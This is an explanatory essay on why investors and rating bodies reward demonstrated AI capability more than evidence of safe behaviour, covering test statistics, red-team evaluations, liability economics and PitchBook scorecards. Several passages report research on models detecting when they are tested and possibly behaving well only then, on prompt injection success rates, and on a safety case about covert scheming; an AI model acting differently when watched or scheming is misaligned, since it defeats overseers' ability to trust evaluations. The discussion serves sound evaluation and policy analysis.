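# How investors and rating bodies value AI capability compared with assurance of safe behaviour

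## How does showing that an AI can do something differ from showing that it behaves safely?

Investors, lenders, insurers and rating bodies judge AI companies and their products on evidence, and evidence about an AI system comes in two main kinds. A capability demonstration, such as a live demo or a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), shows that the system can do a task at least once, or on average. Safety assurance is evidence, open to checking by others, that the system will avoid harmful behaviour across the conditions it will meet. These include edge cases, which are rare, unusual or hostile situations where a system that normally works may fail. The weight investors and rating bodies give each kind of evidence affects which one companies work to produce.

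A single success can settle a capability claim. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites one from November 2026, a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The mathematician Levent Alpöge found it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof would stand no matter how many other conjectures Claude had failed to prove that month. A claim about average performance takes more trials, though still not many. If a model answers 90% of 400 questions correctly, its true average on similar questions is within about three percentage points of that score, at 95% confidence. Such scores fit easily into an announcement. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the launch page gave a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that tests models in unfamiliar environments.

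A safety claim covers all the cases that may arise, and nobody has tried most of them. No number of successful tests can prove the strict form of such a claim ("this model will never help anyone make a nerve agent"), which a single failure would refute. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the same launch, acknowledges that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Engineers in older industries therefore make a weaker claim, that failures are rarer than some stated rate, and testers can at least work out how much testing is needed to support it.

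### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of trials and the trials are independent of one another. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who wants 95% confidence needs n large enough that a system failing at rate p would get through cleanly only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

After n trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 appears because ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when the failure rate p is small. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug companies apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in their trials. To be 95% confident that failures are rarer than 1 in 10,000, a tester needs 29,956 trials without a failure.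 If one trial fails, the tester needs roughly 47,000 in total.

Public safety tests are much smaller than that. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight widely used sets of test prompts, of which the largest had 2,100 and the much-cited AdvBench had 520. (Red-teaming means trying to provoke a system into harmful behaviour.) Kaur's calculations give the chance that a model with a given true failure rate passes without a single failure:

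| True failure rate | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Kaur argues against dismissing safety benchmarks, and the case is good for common harms. A run of 520 prompts without a failure is nearly 14 times as likely from a model that fails 0.5% of the time as from one that fails 1% of the time. A single failure still points to the lower rate, though less strongly, because a model with the higher rate would fail about five times on average. Skilled testers can also provide stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. In an illustrative calculation, Kaur supposes an attack campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models and only 10%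 of safe ones. If the campaign does not break a model, that result provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 fixed prompts would for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 trials.

A large developer can run thirty thousand trials. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra through a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks before release. But a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 may be far too high. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can look safe in a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it is handling billions of requests. At 1 in 10,000, a billion requests would produce 100,000 failures. As a partial remedy, Jones and colleagues extrapolated from the queries most likely to draw out bad behaviour, which let them forecast failures at up to a thousand times the number of queries tested. Direct testing becomes impractical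 when the acceptable failure rate is very low, as it is in aviation. The US regulator's target, quoted in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a single aircraft would have to fly for about 340,000 years without such an error to show that it met the target.

### Why even 30,000 clean trials can fall short

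The rule bounds failures only on cases like those in the test. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a second test set, HarmBench, with 9,089 queries that real users had sent to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. A model could have a clean record on the test and still fail constantly on a kind of request that the test lacks. The comparison covers only ordinary use, because Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks. The rule also assumes that results are independent, but test writers tend to write many prompts from a few templates. With 25 prompts to a template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 30,000 prompts carry about as much information as 9,000 independent ones.

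Attackers make safety harder to show because they don't pick their requests at random; they keep trying and repeat whatever works. One OpenAI test accounts for this by passing a model only if it withstands every attempt the attacker is allowed. A model with a high average score can still fail against a persistent attacker. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are hostile instructions hidden in material that the model reads, up from 96.23%. Even after this large improvement, an attacker would have an even chance of getting through at least once in about 330 attempts, if attempts at that rate were independent.

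The third weakness is that a model may detect that it is being tested, which running more trials does not fix. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. A model that can tell the difference might behave well only during tests. It might also behave badly in a test because it has detected that the situation isn't real.

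The evidence is less clear on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's awareness of being tested changed its safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a contrary finding that reasoning models behave much the same when they say they are being tested. While this remains disputed, Apollo Research, an independent tester with early access to GPT-6 Astra, has concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, according to the news site Transformer. Even thirty thousand trials without misbehaviour would establish only how such a model behaves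 in tests.

Developers have begun to supplement test counts with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Assessing them takes expertise. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six outside reviewers, each working about a day a week for three months, examined Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. One premise was that causing severe harm under ordinary oversight requires the stealth of a top human operator. As a counterexample, the reviewers cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million in 2012, without any concealment, when a faulty software release sent over four million orders into the market within 45 minutes.

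### Humanity's First Exam

Averages conceal failures even when the questions are easy and nobody is attacking the model. Kelly and colleagues at Google built Humanity's First Exam to measure how much they conceal. A typical question asks how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The team kept a question only if at least one model on a trial panel got it wrong and at least three of four people got it right. Each question has three close variants, with objects renamed or clauses reordered, making 136 families of four, or 544 prompts.

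Eighteen models answered every prompt six times. On a single try, the best five were right 96% to 98% of the time. With 16 tries at each family of four prompts, four per prompt, all five got at least one answer right in every family. When all 16 answers had to be right, the five averaged 86%, from 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Small gaps between models on a single try became large when every answer had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on the first measure and by 29.4 points on the second.

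If mistakes fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would give 16 correct answers in a row only about 61% of the time. The leading models beat that figure because their mistakes cluster on particular prompts. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall in consistency came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half came from prompts it sometimes got right. Repeating each prompt helps testers find the occasional failures, but finding more of the consistent failures requires a wider range of prompts.

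The 86% is not an estimate of how often these models fail in daily use, because the team chose questions that a model had already got wrong. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, but nobody measured their consistency over repeated tries. The exam measures reliability rather than safety, since errors such as miscounting mugs harm no one and a model could be perfectly reliable at something dangerous. Customers may well pay for reliability whether or not they care about safety.

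Rabanser and colleagues studied AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools. Across 15 models released over 24 months, accuracy improved a lot but reliability improved only slightly. The researchers left safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still get a high average. The newest models broke rules markedly less often in simulated customer-service work, so capability and safety can improve together.

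### Who does the valuing, and what counts as a price

Different kinds of investor and rating body want different things from this evidence. Venture funds buy shares in young companies and expect a few great successes to make up for many failures. A fund gains when a company's valuation (its total worth at the latest share price) rises, and it can lose no more than it invested. Shareholders in a listed company are in the same position, except that they can sell on any trading day. Lenders, including bond buyers, receive fixed interest. They gain little if the borrower doubles in worth and may lose most of their money if it collapses, so they have more reason to study what could go wrong.

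Insurers collect premiums and pay for the losses a policy covers, so an AI failure can cost them money unless the policy excludes that kind of loss. Credit agencies such as Moody's and S&P publish opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower usually pays for the rating, so an agency can earn fees but also risks its reputation. Auditors check a company's claims against a stated standard. The company usually pays them too, and they may face lawsuits if they approve a false claim. The makers of safety scorecards, often non-profit groups, grade companies or models on safety practices or test results. They can gain influence or lose credibility, but usually have no financial stake in the grade.

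Investors price safety when evidence of safe behaviour measurably changes a company's share price, interest rate, insurance premium or access to money. If two companies differ only in that evidence, and a lender charges the one with better evidence 6% and the other 6.5%, the evidence is worth $5 million a year on a $1 billion loan. An investor who says in a survey that safety matters but pays the same for both companies has not priced it. A fall in a company's shares after an accident is only weak evidence that investors price safety, because they may mark down harm that has happened and still pay nothing for proof beforehand that it was unlikely. Real companies also differ in more than their safety evidence. The one with the best evidence may also have the best model, and its higher share price could be due to the model alone.

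## Why might a rational investor pay for capability and not for safety?

In economics, a rational investor pays for something only if it adds more to an investment's value than it costs. Such an investor could believe that an AI system might do enormous harm and still refuse to fund a measure that would prevent it. Economic theory offers two main reasons. Owners keep much of what a more capable product earns but bear only part of the harm that an unsafe one causes. They also learn a lot from a successful demonstration but very little from a safety test that finds no problems. Most of this theory is decades older than today's AI industry, and a recent economic model of that industry partly contradicts it.

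### What the owners could gain or lose

Suppose a venture fund puts $10 million into each of 20 young companies. Fifteen fail, four return the money, and one returns 50 times the stake. The fund ends with $540 million, $500 million of it from one company. A precaution that saved one of the failed companies and recovered its $10 million would increase the total by less than 2%. An advance in capability that raised the best company's value by half would add $250 million. A fund manager with these odds has good reason to consider how large a product could become before considering what could go wrong.

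This reasoning weakens once a company has succeeded. A fund whose stake in one AI developer makes up most of its value would lose heavily if that developer collapsed, so it should care about anything that might cause a collapse. But limited liability caps its loss at what it invested, so it has no financial reason to care how much more harm is done once its stake is worthless.

Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a safety measure that removes a 1% chance of an accident. The accident would cause $50 billion of harm, but the company could pay only $5 billion before it ran out of money. The measure would prevent $500 million of expected harm, but it would save the company at most $50 million in expected losses, which is less than the measure costs.

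| | Society | Owners |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Value of removing a 1% chance of it | $500 million | $50 million |
| Cost of the measure | $100 million | $100 million |
| Net result of buying it | gain of $400 million | loss of $50 million |

Owners who know these figures and weigh them correctly will reject the measure. The other $450 million of expected harm is an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the transaction.

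The owners would change their minds if the accident could cost them more than $10 billion. They could lose the company's future profits as well as its cash. If the market valued the company at $100 billion and the accident would ruin it, removing the 1% chance of an accident would be worth $1 billion to them. A rising valuation therefore gives owners more reason to be careful, as long as the accident would bring the company down.

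Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out the general case. A judgment-proof party is one that cannot pay in full what a court orders it to pay. Someone with $30,000, in Shavell's example, will treat an accident that brings $100,000 of liability exactly like one that brings $30,000. Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the chance of an accident, which falls as care increases, h the harm, and y the assets of whoever causes it. Society does best with the level of care that minimises

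x + p(x)h

Under strict liability, whoever causes harm must pay for it, however careful they were. A company that is neutral about risk, and whose assets are smaller than the harm, will then minimise

x + p(x)y

A company with $5 billion in assets takes the same care whether the worst accident would cost $6 billion or $6 trillion, because it can lose no more than its assets. Shavell proves that a company with few enough assets takes no care at all. The limit on losses also encourages companies to start activities they should avoid. Shavell imagines an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Such a company also has less reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses it would not have to pay anyway.

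Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence, where a company pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Suppose the measure in the example would cut the chance of the accident from 3% to 2%. Under strict liability, it would still save the owners only $50 million. Under negligence, if courts treated the measure as adequate care, buying it would free the company from liability. That would save the owners 3% of $5 billion, or $150 million, so they would buy it. But courts would first have to decide what adequate care is, which is hard when testers cannot show how often a system fails.

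Owners' incentive to take a precaution also depends on whether it makes an accident less likely or less harmful, as Dari Mattiacci (2003) pointed out. A measure might leave an accident just as likely but cut the harm from $50 billion to $10 billion. If the accident has a 1% chance of happening, the measure is worth $400 million to society but nothing to owners who can pay only $5 billion, because the accident ruins them either way. An emergency shutdown system or a plan for containing an accident could be such a measure.

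Some companies make the problem worse by deliberately arranging their borrowing so that little is left for accident victims to claim, a practice Che and Spier studied. Their opening example is New York City, where taxi and livery accidents rose 41% in the 1990s and many victims could not collect the money courts had awarded them.

The example also assumes that victims of an AI accident could successfully sue for everything the company owned. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, are uncertain whether existing liability law can handle such cases. Victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread among model developers, application builders and users. If the victims had only an even chance of winning, the measure would be worth $25 million to the owners.

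### The cost of delay

Lost time can cost a developer more than the safety work itself. Suppose the $100 million measure also delays a new model by two months, and each month's lead over rivals is worth $200 million in profit. The total cost to the owners rises to $500 million. Delay costs a company in a race more than it costs society, because much of the extra $400 million goes to rivals that sell customers a similar product.

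If every developer accepted the same delay, none would fall behind, but no company can arrange that alone. The Stanford economist Charles Jones calls this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off. He told Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, that each lab thinks slowing down will not change what happens and that it may be safer than the others, so it had better stay in the race.

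Research on other industries supports the concern. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), firms in highly competitive markets tend to underinvest in safety when fixed costs are high, each extra sale costs little, and the product becomes more useful as more people use it. Large AI models meet at least the first condition, since training one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A long gap between an action and its harm adds to the problem. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model of safety testing, in which developers without outside evaluators soon cut spending on new tests under market pressure, and dangerous capabilities then go unnoticed for longer.

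AI companies also share a reputation. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, could devastate the whole sector. A company that prevents such an accident also protects its rivals, but pays the full cost itself. An investor who owned shares in every leading developer would have more reason to pay for prevention, and might even favour a joint delay, but would still ignore harm to anyone outside the portfolio.

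### What society should be willing to pay

Human extinction is the extreme case of a harm that owners cannot pay for. Jones (2025) estimated the value of reducing that risk in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual US economic output per person.

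Only part of that sum is worth spending, because money may do little to reduce the risk. In Jones's model, the best ratio of safety spending to consumption is the product of three numbers:

effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of remaining life

For a rough lower estimate, Jones assumes that a 1% increase in spending would reduce the risk by 0.01% of its current level. He sets the risk at 1% and values an average American's remaining life at 180 years of consumption. The product, 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, is 1.8%.

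The full calculation gives larger figures. In the baseline case, where the risk is 1% over a decade and unlimited spending could remove half of it, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year. In 10 million simulations that Jones ran with different assumptions, the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about 65% of runs. Gilson puts 1% of US GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones places no value on future generations in these calculations. Shulman and Thornley also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without any special concern for the distant future, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

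But in a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend was zero. This happens when the risk is very small or when spending does little to reduce it. A risk of 0.1% would be small enough if the other baseline assumptions stayed the same. The best amount also depends heavily on how much of the removable risk would be eliminated by spending a year's entire GDP. Jones had no measurement of this and let it vary from nothing to 99%. His results show that the stakes could be very large, but a government could not use them to set a budget.

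Shareholders have a personal reason to prevent such a catastrophe, since they would die along with everyone else. But buying shares in a more careful company is a poor way to do so, because one person's purchase hardly changes the risk and everyone shares the benefit of any reduction. Jones concludes that AI labs' actions have huge externalities and that a market without intervention is almost certainly inefficient. He raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

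### What an investor learns from a test

Even owners who would pay for every dollar of harm would need to know whether a system was safe. Suppose an investor starts with even odds that a system is capable and then watches it pass a demonstration. A capable system passes 90% of the time and an incapable one 1% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, gives

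P(capable, given a pass) = (0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 99%

The investor also starts with even odds that the system is safe. It passes a safety test that safe systems always pass and unsafe ones pass 90% of the time:

P(safe, given a pass) = (0.5 × 1.00) / (0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 53%

The second result barely changes the investor's mind, because most unsafe systems also pass the test. The system would need to pass 43 independent tests of this kind to provide as much evidence as the one demonstration.

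The difference affects prices even if the investor cares equally about both qualities. Say the company is worth $10 billion if its system is capable and $1 billion if it isn't. The demonstration raises the company's expected worth from $5.5 billion to $9.9 billion. If the same amounts depended on safety instead, the safety test would raise the expected worth to only about $5.7 billion.

An owner who plans to sell soon has even less reason to buy the $100 million measure in the earlier example. Suppose investors think the company is equally likely to have bought it or not. A company without the measure has an expected loss of $50 million, so investors take $25 million off the price. If the company takes a safety test, they take off $23.7 million if it passes and the full $50 million if it fails. A company with the measure always passes, while one without it passes 90% of the time, so its average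 deduction is $26.3 million. Buying the measure therefore raises the sale price by about $2.6 million on average, although the measure is worth $50 million to an owner who stays and $500 million to society.

Investors learn far more from a failed safety test than from a passed one. Only unsafe systems fail this test, so a single failure shows that a system is unsafe. Investors may therefore react strongly to failures while paying almost nothing for a clean record.

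These results depend on the quality of the tests. If a model withstood the attack campaign that Kaur imagined, an investor could go from even odds to 90% confidence that it was safe. Demonstrations can also be much weaker evidence than they seem. An incapable system that succeeds once in 100 attempts on average has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If the company showed only its best attempt, an investor who knew this and started from even odds should be only about 61% confident that the system was capable.

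### Why careful companies may go unrewarded

Developers usually know more about their systems than investors do, including which safety problems came up during development and how their models performed in internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that developers keep much of this information to themselves. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed how badly a market can work when sellers know more than buyers. Its main example was the market for used cars, where "lemons" are the bad ones.

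Suppose the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. Each owner values a car at its quality, and each buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every sale would benefit both sides. Buyers cannot tell the cars apart. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which makes them worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody buys. At a lower price, the owners of the best remaining cars also refuse to sell. At any price, the cars on offer are worth at most three-quarters of that price to buyers, so no cars are sold.

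Something similar could happen to safety work. Suppose half of all AI companies spend $100 million each on safety, and investors would add $150 million to a company's value if they could confirm the spending. Since they cannot, they add the average, $75 million, to every company. The careful companies lose $25 million each and the careless ones gain $75 million. As careful companies stop spending on safety, the average falls until investors add nothing. Akerlof observed that in markets like this the returns to good quality go mainly to sellers as a group.

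This argument applies only where developers know more than investors. When failures are very rare, developers may be almost as uncertain as everyone else. Akerlof found that when buyers and sellers share the same uncertain estimate of quality, trade continues at a price that reflects expected quality. A developer can then still sell its shares, but it cannot get a higher price for safety that it has no way to verify.

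A careful company may be able to prove that it is careful by doing something a careless one would find too expensive. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) describes how education can work this way. Suppose employers pay able workers 2 and others 1, and a course takes effort equivalent to 0.75 in pay for able workers and 1.5 for others. If the course brings the higher pay, able workers gain by taking it, while the others would lose and so don't take it. Employers can then trust the qualification even if the course teaches nothing useful.

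A live demonstration can be a good signal in Spence's sense, because a company without a capable system would find it hard to stage one honestly. A statement of safety principles is a poor signal, because a careless company can publish the same words just as easily. A promise of compensation would be a better one. Suppose a developer promises customers $1 billion after a serious failure. The promise's expected cost is $10 million if the chance of failure is 1%, and $200 million if it is 20%. If investors add $100 million to the value of any company that makes the promise, only the safer company gains from making it. But investors should ignore the promise if the company could never pay $1 billion, so the judgment-proof problem weakens this remedy too. An outside examiner may also make a safety claim believable, if the company paying for the examination cannot influence the findings.

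Measuring only part of a company's work can draw effort away from the rest. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, considered workers who have several tasks, some easier to measure than others. When the tasks compete for a worker's time, a bonus for one reduces effort on the others. A school that pays teachers by exam results may get better results but less of what exams don't measure. They used this to explain why employers sometimes pay a fixed wage even when they can measure output well.

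An AI company can use its computing power and its researchers' time to raise benchmark scores or to find rare failures. If investors reward only the scores, managers have a reason to shift both resources towards raising them. Investors cannot easily copy the fixed wage, because shareholders earn whatever the shares gain. Managers have less reason to shift resources away from safety where the same work improves both capability and safety, as may have happened with the newest models that Rabanser and colleagues tested.

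### The argument that customers will pay

Investors may reward safety without ever examining it. If customers pay more for a safer model, the developer's profits will rise and so should its share price. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, gives this argument a mathematical form. One provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. They might be travel agencies that use it to answer customers, and they risk trouble if it gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The game has four stages:

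1. The provider decides how much to invest in the model's safety, for example by collecting more training data.
2. Each firm negotiates an access fee with the provider.
3. Each firm decides how much extra safety training to pay for itself.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and prices adjust until customers buy it all.

Each party anticipates the later stages, so Tsoy solves the game backwards from the last one. The central formula gives a firm's cost per unit of output:

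c = a + b/n^β

Here n is the amount of useful safety data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b sets how much accidents add when safety training is at its minimum. The exponent β sets how quickly more data lowers the cost. The formula is based on the finding that machine learning errors tend to fall as a power of the amount of data. Suppose a is $1, b is 50 cents and β is 0.5. The cost is $1.50 with one unit of data, $1.05 with 100 units and $1.005 with 10,000. The first units therefore save much more than later ones.

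A firm pays for safety training because it lowers costs, which lets the firm earn more on each sale and take sales from its rivals. In Tsoy's equations, when ten firms sell products that are halfway between unrelated and identical, a firm that cuts its own costs gains four times as much as the whole industry does, because most of its gain comes at the expense of the other nine. Firms therefore invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Competition encourages safety in this way, but it can also lower investment by reducing the profits that fund it.

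In the basic model, the provider bears none of the accident costs, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because a safer model saves its customers money and it can charge them a higher fee. One improvement also serves every customer at once. But the provider may invest too little because it receives only part of what its customers save. Suppose it can bargain for half of the gains and charges a flat subscription, and that 10,000 of its general-purpose examples are only as useful to a firm as 100 of the firm's own. If firms also train the model themselves, the equations imply that the provider invests about a quarter of what would be best for the industry. The firms make up the shortfall, each at its own expense. They would gain as a group by paying the provider to do more, but they don't because each negotiates only its own fee.

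Making the provider legally liable may not help. If a regulator only divides the existing liability between provider and firms, the provider recovers its share through higher fees and investment stays the same. New liability gives both sides more reason to invest, but it also reduces their profits. Which effect is stronger depends on what share of accidents safety training can prevent.

Tsoy's argument is persuasive for everyday errors, but it has limits, most of which he states. The formulas are approximations for markets in which AI lowers costs without letting one firm drive out the rest. They also assume that extra safety training never makes a model less useful. Tsoy argues that several providers would reduce fees without changing investment, but no provider in his model gains by releasing first. The model therefore cannot show whether a race to release first would cancel the benefits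 of competition among customers.

The most important limit of Tsoy's analysis is that it leaves out catastrophic risk. The cost formula suits errors such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, which happen often enough to appear in a firm's accounts and become rarer in a predictable way as data increases. If a travel agency ran a 1% risk of a $50 billion accident, its accounts would not show the risk until the accident happened. Most of the victims might have no dealings with the agency or the provider, and limited liability also limits what the agency's owners can lose. The main analysis also leaves direct harm to consumers out of its measure of welfare. When Tsoy adds it in an appendix, the best level of investment does not always rise, because safer models cost less to use, so firms produce more with them, and the extra output brings some accidents that training cannot prevent.

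Tsoy and Shavell can therefore both be right. Customers have good reason to pay to reduce mistakes that cost them money, but they and the owners have less reason to pay to prevent a disaster that would mostly harm other people.

### How much of this has anyone observed?

Bengio and colleagues list market failures among the main obstacles to managing AI risk. They note that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are widely spread, delayed or hard to trace. For example, when someone uses an AI system to make a sexual image of a person without consent, the harm to the victim does not appear in the developer's accounts. The researchers are more cautious about competition, writing that firms that invest heavily in reducing risk "may" fall behind faster rivals. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted safety measures, which a simple model of profit-seeking might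 not predict, but Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well those measures work in the long run.

The 2025 edition acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and based its concern on economic principles and research in other fields. Market prices can provide an indirect test. If owners care only about their own losses, a company's shares should fall after a failure that costs it customers or brings a fine, but hardly move on evidence of harm to strangers. If the main obstacle is that investors cannot verify safety, companies should earn more from safety wherever checking it is cheap and reliable. Tsoy's model implies that business customers should already be paying more for AI that makes fewer costly mistakes.

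## What do investors check before they fund an AI company?

Before investing, investors examine a company's accounts, contracts, management and product for reasons to pay less or decline to invest, a process called due diligence. Safety can affect the price at this stage only if investors check it. PitchBook, a data company owned by the investment researcher Morningstar, published one set of criteria in March 2026. These are an analyst's advice and do not record what any fund did, but PitchBook gives the weights and marks, so readers can check whether they cover safety.

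### PitchBook's five measures

In *Ranking the AI Giants*, Rolfes (2026) scored five private companies on what PitchBook calls AI Business Quality. Each company's score is the weighted average of its marks out of 10 on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Weight | What it covers | What earns a 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue quality | 25% | Whether customers stay, spend more and sign long contracts | Existing customers spend over 40% more each year, and businesses supply 80% of revenue on multi-year contracts |
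| Capital efficiency | 20% | Annual revenue per dollar raised from investors | Over 50 cents per dollar, with cash left over |
| Governance optionality | 20% | Freedom to list shares, merge or raise money | A simple structure that could list at once |
| Moat durability | 20% | Advantages that rivals cannot easily copy | Several advantages that strengthen one another |
| Computing independence | 15% | Control over chips and data centres | Fully owned infrastructure |

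Four of the five companies build frontier models. The fifth, Databricks, mainly sells software for managing business data. Revenue here is annualised, meaning the latest month's recurring revenue multiplied by 12.

| Company | Valuation | Revenue | Score | Revenue quality | Capital efficiency | Governance | Moat | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks | $134bn | $5.4bn | 8.7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
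| Anthropic | $380bn | $14bn | 7.4 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| xAI | $250bn | $3.2bn | 5.4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| OpenAI | $840bn | $20bn | 4.8 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Safe Superintelligence | $32bn | none | 2.3 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

Rolfes's main finding was that higher-priced companies had lower scores. Investors valued OpenAI at $175 billion per point of its score and Databricks at $15.4 billion per point. OpenAI's valuation had just risen from $500 billion to $840 billion while its annualised revenue stayed at $20 billion. Rolfes concluded that the market was pricing "narrative and optionality", meaning a story about the future and the chance of an enormous success. Morningstar's *Which of the 3 Giant AI IPOs Should You Buy?* reported the finding as a "quality inversion".

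The evidence for an inverse relation between price and score is weak, because four or five companies are too few to establish a pattern. Across Databricks, Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, the correlation is about −0.7, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relation. Adding Safe Superintelligence, which has both the lowest score and the lowest price, brings it to roughly zero. By July, when Rolfes (2026), in *OpenAI*, updated the scores, Anthropic had reached 8.2 points and $965 billion, ahead of OpenAI on both. The four model builders then ranked in the same order by price as by score.

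A month later PitchBook also changed its interpretation. Granda, Rolfes and Wilkins (2026), in *Global Unicorn Tracker*, scored 18 of the largest private companies with a revised method and attributed the gap between price and quality to "scarcity and scale, not mispricing". Anthropic scored 6.8 and OpenAI 6.0, a difference of 0.8 points, down from 3.7 in July. PitchBook warns against comparing scores across the two methods. Still, investors can't use a score that depends this much on the method to judge precisely how much better one company is than another. Many of the inputs are also estimates, because private companies disclose so little.

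### Where safety enters the score

None of the five dimensions measures how a company's models behave. Governance optionality seems the closest. It covers the board, dependence on key people and the company's position with regulators, and treats them all as things that help or hinder a deal. In June, *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026) attributed OpenAI's mark of 4 to the undisclosed number of share warrants its non-profit foundation holds, the undisclosed stake of its chief executive, Sam Altman, a congressional inquiry, and the crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then took him back. Granda and colleagues also listed the non-profit foundation's continuing control of OpenAI among the model builders' disadvantages, though someone worried about safety might well count that control as a protection.

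Anthropic refused to let the US government use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 a presidential order banned federal agencies from using its technology. As a result, Rolfes lowered Anthropic's governance mark, while stating that the quality of its governance had not declined and that the company just had less freedom to act. Hours after the order, OpenAI signed a Pentagon agreement with what Rolfes describes as functionally identical restrictions. The direct cost to Anthropic was a contract worth about $200 million, or 1.4% of its annualised revenue.

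Safety plays a small part in the assessment of moats. Rolfes rates each company on six kinds of advantage, including "enterprise trust", which depends on compliance certificates, share of the business market and "safety positioning". On enterprise trust, Anthropic and Databricks get 5 out of 5, OpenAI gets 3, xAI gets 2, and Safe Superintelligence, whose whole purpose is safe AI, gets 1.

Positioning is how a company presents itself and isn't evidence of how its models behave. For capability, however, Rolfes uses test results, including SWE-bench (software-repair tasks) and ARC-AGI-2 (reasoning puzzles). Suppose the six advantages count equally towards the moat mark and the three inputs equally towards trust. Safety positioning would then make up about 1% of the total score, and the benchmark results about 3%. A company that went from the worst possible safety positioning to the best would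 gain a tenth of a point.

Safety may have more influence through revenue. Rolfes argues that business customers' trust supports Anthropic's score of 9 for revenue quality, the most heavily weighted dimension, and that the stand against the Pentagon may win it more customers. This is the mechanism Tsoy describes, in which customers pay for safety and investors notice only the sales. The evidence for it here is thin. Anthropic's business subscriptions quadrupled, but the growth came between January 1 and mid-February, before the order.

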